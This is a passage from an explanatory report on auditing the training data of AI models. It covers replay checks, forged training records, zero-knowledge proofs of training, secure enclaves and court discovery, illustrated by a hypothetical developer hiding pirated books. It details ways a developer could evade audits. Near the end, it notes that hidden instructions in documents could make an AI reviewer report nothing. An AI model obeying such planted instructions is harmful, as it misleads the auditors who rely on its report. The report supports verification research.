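*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included all seven inventors of the method, found that this attack relied on lenient audit settings. In one experiment, the auditor let the weights differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. The auditor could prevent the attack by insisting on shorter segments. But the paper also describes attacks that need even less computation and work under many settings. One exploits the rule of checking only the largest updates. The thief includes a few large, genuine updates for the auditor to repeat, and fakes the rest.

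Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably robust check without a better understanding of how training behaves. Making the threshold proportional to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. Two years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, wrote that the weakness was still unrepaired. In their alternative, the auditor doesn't need the training data. She makes synthetic data that would move the weights along each claimant's logged path, tests how well models trained on it perform, and accepts the claimant whose log does best. That suits a dispute between two companies, but an auditor checking Fennick's log would have no rival log to compare it with.

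Fennick also differs from a thief, who fakes a log to save computing. Fennick has already paid for a real training run and might be willing to pay more to hide the books.

### The training transcript and its seed

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for this situation, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the auditor the training transcript, which here also includes the code and the order of the data. Shavit also proposed the fingerprints on chips, which an inspector can use only if she can tell a genuine transcript from a false one.

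The protocol ties the dataset to the training run through a random seed, a number from which a program derives all its "random" choices. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(d_1) H(d_2) … H(d_n) r )

where H is the hash function, d_1 to d_n are the documents and r is the developer's number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the documents, and which of them the developer must hold out of training for later comparisons.

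Suppose Fennick trained on everything, including the books, and then deleted the books from the transcript. The shorter dataset would have a different hash and therefore a different seed, which would set different starting weights and a different document order. The auditor would immediately notice the mismatch. The seed also prevents Fennick from inventing documents that push the weights in a convenient direction. Changing a single character in a document would change the seed and reorder all the documents, so Fennick could not know what the weights would be when training reached that document.

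Even with the seed, Fennick could plan the lie in advance by computing the seed from the dataset without the books, following the prescribed order, and secretly adding the books during training.

### The memorisation test and the replay check

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor first looks for suspicious segments with a test that takes less. The test measures how much training on a document lowers the model's loss on it. This drop is largest immediately after the training, and the auditor can measure it then because she has the checkpoints from just before and just after each segment.

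She first uses it to check the order of the data. She samples documents from a segment and counts how many gained more from that segment than the median document in the whole dataset. If Fennick had not trained on those documents in that segment, about half would exceed the median, and the chance of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000.

To check that Fennick did not skip part of the segment, she measures what share of its documents gained as little as the bottom tenth of the held-out texts. Skipped documents would behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them would fall in that range. If only 5 per cent of the segment's documents gained that little, Fennick can have skipped at most about half of the segment.

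The replay check is slower but more conclusive. The auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, trains on exactly the data that the transcript lists, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the reported ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. She replays any segment that looked odd in the faster tests or in which the weights moved unusually far, plus some chosen at random.

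Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 18 in all. The tests that don't replay training needed only 1 per cent of the documents. For each segment, the auditor computes four sets of losses on samples of this size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so these tests take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent, of the computation used for the training run. Each replayed segment added another 5.6 per cent.

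They then simulated four ways of cheating:

| Attack | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Reports the beginning of one run and the end of another, which started on secret data | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier segments |
| Interpolation | Hides the jump behind made-up checkpoints, each a weighted average of the two ends | The made-up checkpoints have not memorised the data in their segments |
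| Subtraction | Claims to have trained on documents that it skipped | Too many documents gained as little as the held-out texts |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | The weights move too far, and the replay does not match |

In the subtraction experiments, the test gave a clear signal even when the developer skipped only 5 per cent of a segment. It could be used to check claims about how much data a company trained on, for example if the company exaggerated the amount.

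### Undeclared data

Adding undeclared data is the attack that matters for completeness claims, and it is what Fennick did. In their simulations, Choi and colleagues secretly enlarged one segment, either by 50 per cent with more web text or by 5 per cent with computer code from GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because it can only examine documents that the auditor has, and the developer had trained on all of those. But the extra data had moved the weights unusually far in that segment, and a replay with only the declared data produced different weights.

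Replay can therefore support a claim that nothing else was in the data, which neither membership tests nor extraction can do. It supports the claim only for the segments that the auditor replays. If a share *f* of the segments contains undeclared data and she replays *k* segments at random, her chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 10 per cent of the training segments contain undeclared data, a verifier needs to replay 22 segments, chosen at random, for a 90 per cent chance of replaying at least one affected segment, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. If only 1 per cent of the segments are affected, she needs to replay 230. For a 99 per cent chance, these numbers roughly double, to 44 and 459.

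Suppose Fennick saved 10,000 checkpoints, with 790 million declared tokens between one and the next. It could spread its undeclared books in various ways:

| Undeclared text | Extra text in each affected segment | Random replays for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A million books across all 10,000 segments | 1.3% | 1 |
| A million books in 1,000 segments | 13% | 22 |
| A million books in 100 segments | 127% | about 230 |
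| A hundred books in one segment | 1.3% | 9,000 |

Fennick would find it hard to hide a million books. If it packed them into 100 segments, the weights would change so much in those segments that the auditor could find them without random sampling. If it spread them over the whole run, replaying any segment might reveal them, but only if 1.3 per cent of extra text changes the weights by more than rounding errors do. Choi and colleagues did not test such a small addition.

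A hundred added books, by contrast, would not stand out in the plot of how far the weights moved, and the auditor would have to repeat nine-tenths of the training to have a 90 per cent chance of replaying the right segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not catch small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. A developer might also mask a larger addition by secretly using smaller training steps for a while, so that the weights move no further than usual. A replay of that segment should still fail, but the auditor would have no special reason to choose it.

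Closely spaced checkpoints reduce the computation needed for the replays, because 230 segments out of 10,000 are only 2.3 per cent of the run. But with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, Fennick would have to store 200 gigabytes per checkpoint, or two petabytes in all. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead replay a segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints within it. They suggest the auditor could repeat this procedure until the pieces are small enough for her to check herself.

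The protocol requires Fennick to show the auditor its data, code and weights and to trust her to keep them secret. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim being proved, can reduce how much Fennick has to trust her.

### Forged training records

A transcript that passes every replay may still be false, because a training step depends only on the average of the slopes in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains three documents with slopes 2, 4 and 9, which average 5. If the document with slope 9 is a pirated novel, the developer can replace the whole batch in the record with one whose slopes are 3, 5 and 7, and the record will contain the same step without the novel.

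In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied requests that a company delete a person's data and remove its influence from a model. They concluded that even a complete training record can't formally prove that certain data was absent, because the company could have obtained nearly the same checkpoints from other data, which they called "forgeability". They argue that a company can make auditable claims only about the procedure it followed, and that it needs outside scrutiny to show that it followed that procedure.

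*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned the idea into a developer's defence against the result of a membership test. The developer replaces every batch that contains the disputed item. To do so, it draws many other batches from the rest of its data and keeps the one whose average slopes are closest to the original's. This produces a log of a training run that never used the item. Kong and colleagues produced valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They could not produce them for outliers, because nothing else in the data resembled those images.

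If this worked as well for language models, Fennick could answer the novelist's evidence with a forged log. But MNIST digits are easy to replace because the dataset has thousands of similar ones. In a model with 100 billion weights, the replacement also has to come close to the right average for every weight at once.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured whether forged batches come close enough to pass for rounding errors. They trained four small models with up to 5.7 million weights, repeated the steps ten times to see how much honest results vary, and then ran the published forging attacks:

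- When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error, for models trained with 32-bit numbers or with one kind of 16-bit number. With bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which is common in large training runs, it was still about 100 times as large.
- When the forger had to replace only one item in a batch of 100, the results varied widely. With bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest one.

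Forging was easiest for items on which the model already had a low loss, because they hardly affect the average. But a forger has to succeed at every step that used the item, including the early ones, when losses are still high. Suliman and colleagues also considered exact forgery, which leaves no error. For the simple networks they analysed, infinitely many batches can have the right average, but nearly all contain impossible data, such as pixel values outside the permitted range. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible.

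So forging is a weaker threat than it first appeared if the auditor sets her threshold well, but that is difficult without the developer's hardware. For one of the small models, honest repetitions differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ between types. When the researchers switched on a mode that makes each chip add numbers in a fixed order, the difference fell to zero on the same type of chip but rose to 10⁻⁶ between types. An auditor who set her threshold at 10⁻⁸ after testing only her own type of chip would reject an honest developer that had used the other type.

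Choi and colleagues' seed, which is derived from the dataset's hash, makes forging harder still. Kong's method depends on choosing the replacement batch freely, but the seed determines which documents go into each batch. A forger would have to find a whole dataset whose hash happens to produce the right batches, and the only known way to do that is to keep guessing.

### Replaying a run exactly

If the auditor could reproduce every step exactly, she wouldn't need a threshold, and rounding errors couldn't conceal forged batches or small additions. *Verde* (2025) includes a library, RepOps, which makes different chips add numbers in the same order so that they get identical results. The library covers all the operations that Llama models need. *Verde* is meant for settling disputes between companies that carry out the same training job for a customer. At least two companies must do the work,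 so the total cost is at least twice that of ordinary training, but less than ten times. Fennick would have to use such a library from the first step, because nobody can make a run reproducible after it has finished.

*OVIG* (2026) tolerates differences between chips instead of requiring exact replay, which is hard to combine with the speed optimizations used in large training runs. It compares gradients during a replay rather than only the final distance between two sets of weights, because a single distance can leave room for cheating, especially over long segments.

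The method that deals best with undeclared data so far comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. It records every update as it happens:

1. Before each update, a program on the developer's machine stores short fingerprints of the weights, of the optimiser's state (running averages of past slopes) and of the batch.
2. After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
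3. It then derives a random number from the record and, with a probability of 1 per cent, repeats the update to see whether the declared batch really leads to the new weights.
4. It signs the record and links it to the one before, so that the developer can't remove or replace one later.

The developer can't predict which updates the program will repeat. Nobody has to store thousands of checkpoints, because it repeats them while the old weights are still available. Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the training program, since a developer could otherwise hide data in the code.

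They tested the method on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. In their main tests, training with the method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method almost always detected additions, subtractions and substitutions when the amount of data was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. The memorisation test, which they ran for comparison, could not reliably detect additions.

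The sampling formula also applies here. The program repeats a fixed 1 per cent of updates, so the chance that it misses undeclared data depends on how many updates contain that data. If Fennick's run had a million updates and the books were in 12,500 of them, the chance of repeating none of those would be 0.99^12,500, or less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. With 230 affected updates, the chance of detection would be 90 per cent. A single novel would fit into one update, so the chance of detecting it would be 1 per cent.

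Besides the fingerprint of each batch, the finished record contains a hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length, so a novelist could check whether a passage from her book was in the declared data. The check finds only exact matches, so it would miss a novel that the developer had garbled before training.

The scheme depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program's secret keys by scrambling its code, and they assume that the developer can't alter, copy or imitate the program. That may be reasonable for academic competitions, the setting they had in mind, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would have more reason and more skill to break the protection. For stricter security, they suggest replacing the scrambled code with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly.

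### Data that a model writes during training

Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer has to hash all the data before the first step to compute the seed, and the model has not yet made the attempts it will train on. If data arrives in large portions, the developer can compute a new seed for each, but attempts usually arrive in small portions that depend on the latest weights.

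Fennick could still commit to the problems in advance. If it did not, an outsider could test whether it had used a particular problem. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does this by comparing the released model with a reference checkpoint. Problems the model could solve before the training leave little trace, and the main experiments assume the auditor has labelled examples of the same kind of task.

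Liu and Sharma's recording program might cover more, because it works with any self-contained update. It could in principle record the attempts used in each step of reinforcement learning, although they tested it only on pre-training. But it would not record how the model produced those attempts, because that happens between updates.

The same gap exists for all synthetic data. Suppose Fennick had another model retell each of the million pirated novels in new words and trained on the retellings. It could commit to the retellings, derive the seed from them and list them in the transcript as synthetic text. Every replay would match, because Fennick did train on exactly these tokens. To find the novels, the auditor would need a record of the other model's inputs from Fennick's files, and Fennick may not have kept one.

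## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, Fennick could convince an auditor that it trained its model as declared without revealing its data or weights. Fennick would need a lot of computation to construct the proof, but anyone could then check it in seconds.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Training consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. A verifier, the person who checks the proof, can test a multiplication with far less work than it took. Suppose Fennick multiplies two small matrices, written here row by row, and reports

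(1, 2 | 3, 4) × (5, 6 | 7, 8) = (19, 22 | 43, 51)

The last number should be 50. The verifier can find the error as follows:

1. She draws two random numbers, say 2 and 3.
2. She combines each row of the second matrix with them: 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38.
3. She combines each row of the first matrix with these results: 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104 and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236.
4. She combines each row of Fennick's answer with her random numbers: 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104 and 43 × 2 + 51 × 3 = 239.

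If Fennick's answer were right, the last two steps would give the same results, but one gives 239 where the other gives 236. She would miss this error only if her second random number were 0, a 1 in 2 billion chance if she chooses among 2 billion numbers. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes about 2 trillion operations, while the check takes about 600 million.

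In this example the verifier sees every number. In a zero-knowledge proof, Fennick commits to the matrices before it learns her random numbers, so it can't adjust the matrices afterwards. It also does most of the checking itself and shows her only a few masked values. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method, which halves the problem in each round, so checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions such as exponentials, Fennick proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

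### Proving a whole training run

A zero-knowledge proof of training extends this to every step of a run:

1. Fennick publishes commitments to its dataset, its starting weights and its finished weights.
2. For each training step, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that it computed the slopes correctly, and that it updated the weights by the declared rule.
3. It proves that the weights coming out of each step are the ones going into the next.
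4. It merges the proofs as it goes, by proving at each step that the proof so far was valid. The final proof therefore stays the same size however long the training lasts.

The verifier sees none of the documents or weights, but she does learn how Fennick trained the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure, often a trade secret, is in effect part of the public proof.

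Such a proof would support a completeness claim better than any sample of replays. If Fennick added a hundred undeclared books in one segment, random replays would nearly always miss them, but Fennick could not produce a valid proof for the steps that used them. The approximate forgeries of training records would also fail, because the proof allows no rounding errors.

The proof also has to cover the starting weights. If Fennick took them from a model it had already trained on the pirated books, every later step could still be valid, so Fennick would have to show that it derived the starting weights from a random seed. If it offers the model only as a chatbot, outsiders also need proof that the answers come from the committed weights.

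### What a proof of training costs

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each step, on 16 images, took 22 minutes to prove, though later papers cite about 15 minutes for the same system. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in about a tenth of a second. With batches of 16 million tokens, Fennick's run would have 500,000 steps. Fennick's model has 10,000 times as many weights as the classifier, but even if it were as small, proving the run at 22 minutes per step would take 21 years.

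Researchers have since applied such proofs to larger models by proving a smaller part of the training. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small extra matrices alongside them. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a single chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

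That ratio allows a rough estimate for larger runs, assuming that the computation needed for a proof grows in proportion to the arithmetic in the training, that thousands of chips can share the work without losing efficiency, and that proving full training takes no more computation, relative to the training itself, than proving LoRA. Proving Fennick's pre-training, a run of about eight and a half days on a cluster like Meta's, would take the same chips 23 years. Proving Llama 3.1 405B's would take about 180 years. Other estimates are higher. *Verde* estimates that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves, which would mean 230 years for Fennick.

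Proofs are getting faster, however. In 2024, proving that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text correctly took about 0.39 seconds per token. According to Xia and colleagues' comparison, the company Attestable now reports 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights. The hardware and settings differ, but that is about 20 times as fast for a model more than twice the size. If proofs of training also became 20 times as fast, Fennick's would still take more than a year.

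Another problem is that existing proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimal-like numbers and round after each operation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such a proof therefore verifies a different computation from the one the chips performed.

Their own design, from June 2026, checks the rounded arithmetic the chips actually did, and reduces the computation needed by proving only a sample of the run. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design, and its chips hash selected intermediate results during training. Auditors attach a device to the network cables that hashes the traffic between machines. The auditors later pick steps at random, and the developer re-runs these and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B,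 the researchers estimate this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. They have not measured it, and they expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning. Because it checks only a sample of steps, it would also probably miss a hundred books used in a single step.

### Cheaper proofs and what they leave out

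LoRA proofs start from a finished base model and don't establish how the developer trained it. They could help Fennick show that it didn't use customers' chats in a round of LoRA fine-tuning, but they wouldn't reveal the pirated books, because Fennick used those in pre-training.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds a manifest that records the source and licence of each part of the data. The developer can also declare a limit on how much data it will draw from a source and prove that it stayed within that limit. This is one of the few methods that could confirm a quantity claim. It too works only for small adjustments to a public starting model. To keep the proof's computation manageable, it replaces some functions with approximations, which worsened the fine-tuned model's perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

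In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and the developer proves in under a second that its model is bound to that dataset. Instead of proving each training step, the paper offers "statistical guarantees" that the model could not have reached its state without the data. Such a guarantee would support an inclusion claim but not a completeness claim, because a model trained on pirated novels as well as the hospital's records would still have been exposed to those records.

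In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. This proves nothing about the training data, but it would give the novelist a substitute for the token probabilities that Fennick's chatbot doesn't return. At the reported speed for a model with 13 billion weights, which covers only the main operations, Fennick would need about seven hours to prove the loss on the novelist's 100,000-token book. She would then know the loss for certain, but would still have to work out what it would have been if Fennick had not used her book.

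| Design | Weights in the model | Time to construct the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step | 14–31% of the proving time |
| Akgül and colleagues | not stated | 17–31 seconds per step | under 0.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds per 512 tokens | under 0.5 seconds |

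All these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheat to solve. *ZKPROV*, like most current systems for language models, relies on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Proofs built only from hash functions would probably resist such an attack. In a test by Xia and colleagues on one block of a language model, a hash-based proof was about seven times as large as the elliptic-curve ones but took a third less time to construct. They found no publicly available hash-based system that could handle a whole language model.

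### Letting a challenger dispute a step

A different approach accepts the developer's result unless somebody challenges it. In *Verde*, two companies carry out the same training job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Suppose the run has 500,000 steps and the two companies report different final weights:

1. Each company sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, spaced evenly through the run.
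2. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ.
3. The companies re-run only the stretch before it and send 20 more hashes. After five such rounds, the referee knows the exact step at which they diverged.
4. The companies send hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first one where they had the same inputs but different outputs.
5. The referee repeats that single operation and sees who was wrong.

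The referee accepts the right result if at least one of the two companies is honest. It needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and each company re-runs less than 6 per cent of the training. Both companies must use *Verde*'s library for exact replay, which in one test made training a model with a billion weights about 60 per cent slower.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) replaces the second company with an auditor who repeats the training. The developer has to give the auditor the training settings, the model's design and the random numbers used in training.

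Dispute-based checking takes thousands of times less computation than a full proof, but it doesn't keep the data secret. The challenger needs all the data to repeat the run, and the referee needs access to it too. Few organisations could afford to repeat Fennick's training, and many of those that could are its competitors.

### Secure enclaves

Chips can also vouch for what they computed. A secure enclave is an area of a chip that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter the program's data. Attestation is the procedure by which the chip tells an outsider what it ran. For a training run, it could work like this:

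1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. Fennick loads a training program into the enclave, and the chip hashes the program.
3. The program hashes the dataset as it reads it, trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The chip signs a report containing the three hashes.
5. An outsider checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the program's hash with the published code.

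This is much faster than constructing a proof, because the chip does the training in the normal way and adds only hashing, encryption and signatures. But outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Fennick. According to an account of the *AViD Workshop 2026* by the research organisation FAR.AI, they rely on the manufacturer's design and key management. Enclaves also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

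Physical attacks matter here because Fennick owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and could make AI work appear to be protected by NVIDIA's secure mode when it was not. A developer with such a key could sign a report for a training run that never took place. Enclosures that block or record tampering would help, but someone other than Fennick would have to inspect them.

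Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a problem for governments that don't trust those companies' home countries. They estimate that developing and installing chips built for verification would take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes recording network traffic and examining it on computers with no outside connection. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", in case they mature.

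### When the proof is valid and the description is false

Even if Fennick could prove every step of its training run, the proof would only tie particular bytes to particular weights, and Fennick would still write the description of those bytes itself. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on proofs of training takes the committed dataset as given and does not consider attacks in which the developer chooses or forges it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable to attacks of this kind, in which a developer designs its training data to pass the audit.

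The simplest way for Fennick to cheat would be to label the pirated collection "licensed fiction" in its manifest, and every proof would still be valid. It would help if each publisher signed the hashes of the books it had licensed. Fennick could then prove that every book in its data was signed by a publisher on a public list, without revealing the titles. But unless somebody vetted the list, a data broker that never held the rights could sign too. The proof would also need a rule for deciding which documents are books, since nobody can sign for the trillions of tokens in Common Crawl.

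This requires proofs about the content of the data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the ZkAudit system lets a developer commit to its data and weights, prove that training on that data produced those weights, and answer auditors' questions about the hidden data with further proofs. The novelist could ask whether any document shares a run of 50 tokens with her book, and that check would detect Fennick's copy.

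It would not find machine-written retellings of the novels. An auditor would need a classifier that recognises retold plots to find those, and Fennick would have to prove that it ran the classifier correctly. Running it on all 8 trillion tokens would take a lot of computation, but the auditor could pick passages at random after Fennick had committed to the data. If the retellings made up 1.25 per cent of the text, a sample of 370 passages would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one.

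The classifier's errors are a bigger difficulty. If it flagged every retelling but also 1 per cent of innocent passages, a sample of 370 would produce about eight flags for Fennick and four for an honest developer, too small a difference to prove anything. A sample of 10,000 would produce about 220 flags against 100. At the speed Attestable reports, Fennick could construct the proof for 10,000 passages of 512 tokens in a little over a day on one chip. The auditor would still need to know how often the classifier is wrong on data like Fennick's. She should also keep the classifier secret until Fennick has committed to its data, or Fennick could reword the retellings to get past it.

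Synthetic text is even harder to verify. Suppose an older Fennick model trained on the pirated books, and Fennick used it to write a trillion tokens of new stories for the next one. The stories may not resemble any particular novel, in which case a classifier would find nothing. To rule out such a case, Fennick would have to prove which model wrote the stories and that the model's training data was clean, and do the same for every earlier model in the chain. It couldn't supply these proofs if the text came from another company's model. The proofs would also have to cover the prompts, because Fennick could have pasted the novels into them.

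Whether a retelling is close enough to count as a copy is partly a matter of judgement, which is hard to prove cryptographically. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as a human's opinion. It shows that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, but that one can if the source signs each answer. A panel of readers could therefore sign a verdict on each sampled passage, and Fennick could publish a proof of the total without revealing the passages to the public, though the readers would still see them.

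*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a trusted AI model could read confidential material and release only a harmless result. Both sides would want to inspect the software first. According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how two parties can examine the same code. The model would also have to resist manipulation by the documents it reads, since Fennick could hide instructions in them to report nothing.

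## Inspection by courts, regulators and appointed auditors

Fennick is unlikely to volunteer its dataset or a training transcript to a novelist who suspects it of piracy, but a court or regulator can order Fennick to open its records. An outsider can then search the files for the novelist's books. The records also include emails, invoices and download logs, which can reveal more than the data.

### How experts search a developer's data in a lawsuit

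In an American civil case, each side has to give the other the relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which a group of authors brought in California in 2023, the two sides agreed in 2024 on rules for inspecting training data:

1. OpenAI put the datasets on a secured computer at its San Francisco office, without an internet connection.
2. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, show identification and sign a visitors' log.
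3. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room.
4. They could take notes but could not copy any of the training data into them.

The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, had to search OpenAI's training data for millions of its articles, too many to check by hand. OpenAI gave the newspaper and its fellow plaintiff, the Daily News, two virtual machines (simulated computers on a server) where their experts could run their own search programs. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the programs and results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or original file names. Without these, the lawyers said, the files could not be used to tell where the copied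 articles had gone into OpenAI's models. The lawyers did not think OpenAI had erased the data on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested.

The lawyers also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets with its own tools. That would save a lot of work, but the newspapers would have to trust OpenAI's answer. Even when their own experts search, they depend on OpenAI to load every dataset it used.

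Court orders usually keep such findings confidential. An expert who discovered that a published summary was false could normally use this only in that lawsuit, and other authors would learn of it only if a lawyer or judge mentioned it in a public document.

The novelist would first have to reach discovery. An American judge will dismiss her case if her complaint gives no plausible grounds to believe that Fennick copied her book. In the EU, a court can order a company to produce specific evidence, but only after the claimant has presented the supporting evidence she could reasonably obtain. The novelist has little to present, because her membership test was inconclusive and she could not extract any of her text from the model.

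### What the records revealed about pirated books

Two lawsuits by American authors have shown how developers obtained books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 listed the company's main sources:

| Source | When | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | early 2021 | 196,640 |
| Library Genesis, a pirate library | June 2021 | at least 5 million |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | at least 2 million |
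| Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | from 2024 | millions |

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use under American copyright law, as was scanning the printed copies Anthropic had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

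The ruling describes how Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and had the bindings cut off so the pages could be scanned, whereas the company's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions only "acquired physical texts".

But the ruling mostly establishes what Anthropic copied and stored. According to Alsup, the company selected different sets of books from its library for different models, and kept the pirated copies even after deciding to stop training on them. An EU summary describes the training data of particular models, so anyone checking one would still have to find out which books were used to train which model.

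In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the most revealing evidence came from the company's internal messages, many of which became public in early 2025. According to the authors' lawyers, Meta downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries over file-sharing networks. An engineer wrote that downloading this way from a company laptop didn't feel right. One memo recorded that Meta had approved the use of Library Genesis after raising the matter with "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. The lawyers also said that Meta had used a script to delete copyright notices and acknowledgements from the books, which would have changed each file's hash. Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use in this case, because the 13 authors had not produced enough evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

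No test of a model could have shown where Meta got the files. If Fennick had kept its download log, the log would refute the claim "We excluded known collections of pirated books".

### What a text search can miss

If a court lets the novelist's expert search Fennick's 8 trillion tokens, the expert will probably look for runs of words that match the novel exactly. The expert has to decide how long the runs should be, because short runs often match other books by accident and small changes to the text easily keep long ones from matching.

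For example, suppose the pirated copy is a scan in which the software misread 2 per cent of the words at random. A run of five words then has a 90 per cent chance of being intact (0.98^5), but a run of 50 words has only a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50). The expert can easily make up for this by searching for more passages. If she tries 20 different 50-word passages, the chance that all of them contain an error is less than 1 in 8,000.

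Deliberate changes are harder to detect. If Fennick had replaced half the words at random before training, almost no 50-word runs and only 3 per cent of five-word runs would remain. A 75,000-word novel would still have about 2,300 five-word matches in a single file, though, and an expert who counted matches per file would notice them. The expert would find almost nothing if Fennick had trained on a paraphrase or a translation.

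*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford University, uses the *Tremblay* inspection to illustrate how an inspector without technical training might search only for exact strings, even though she wants to know whether the developer used the work in any form. The researchers call for tests that don't depend on matching words.

The expert could search by meaning. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. She then looks for the passages closest to those in the novel. At 500 tokens per passage, she would need 16 billion embeddings for Fennick's data, which takes far more computing than a text search. The search would only rank passages by similarity, so somebody would have to judge whether the closest ones were retellings of the novel or just similar stories.

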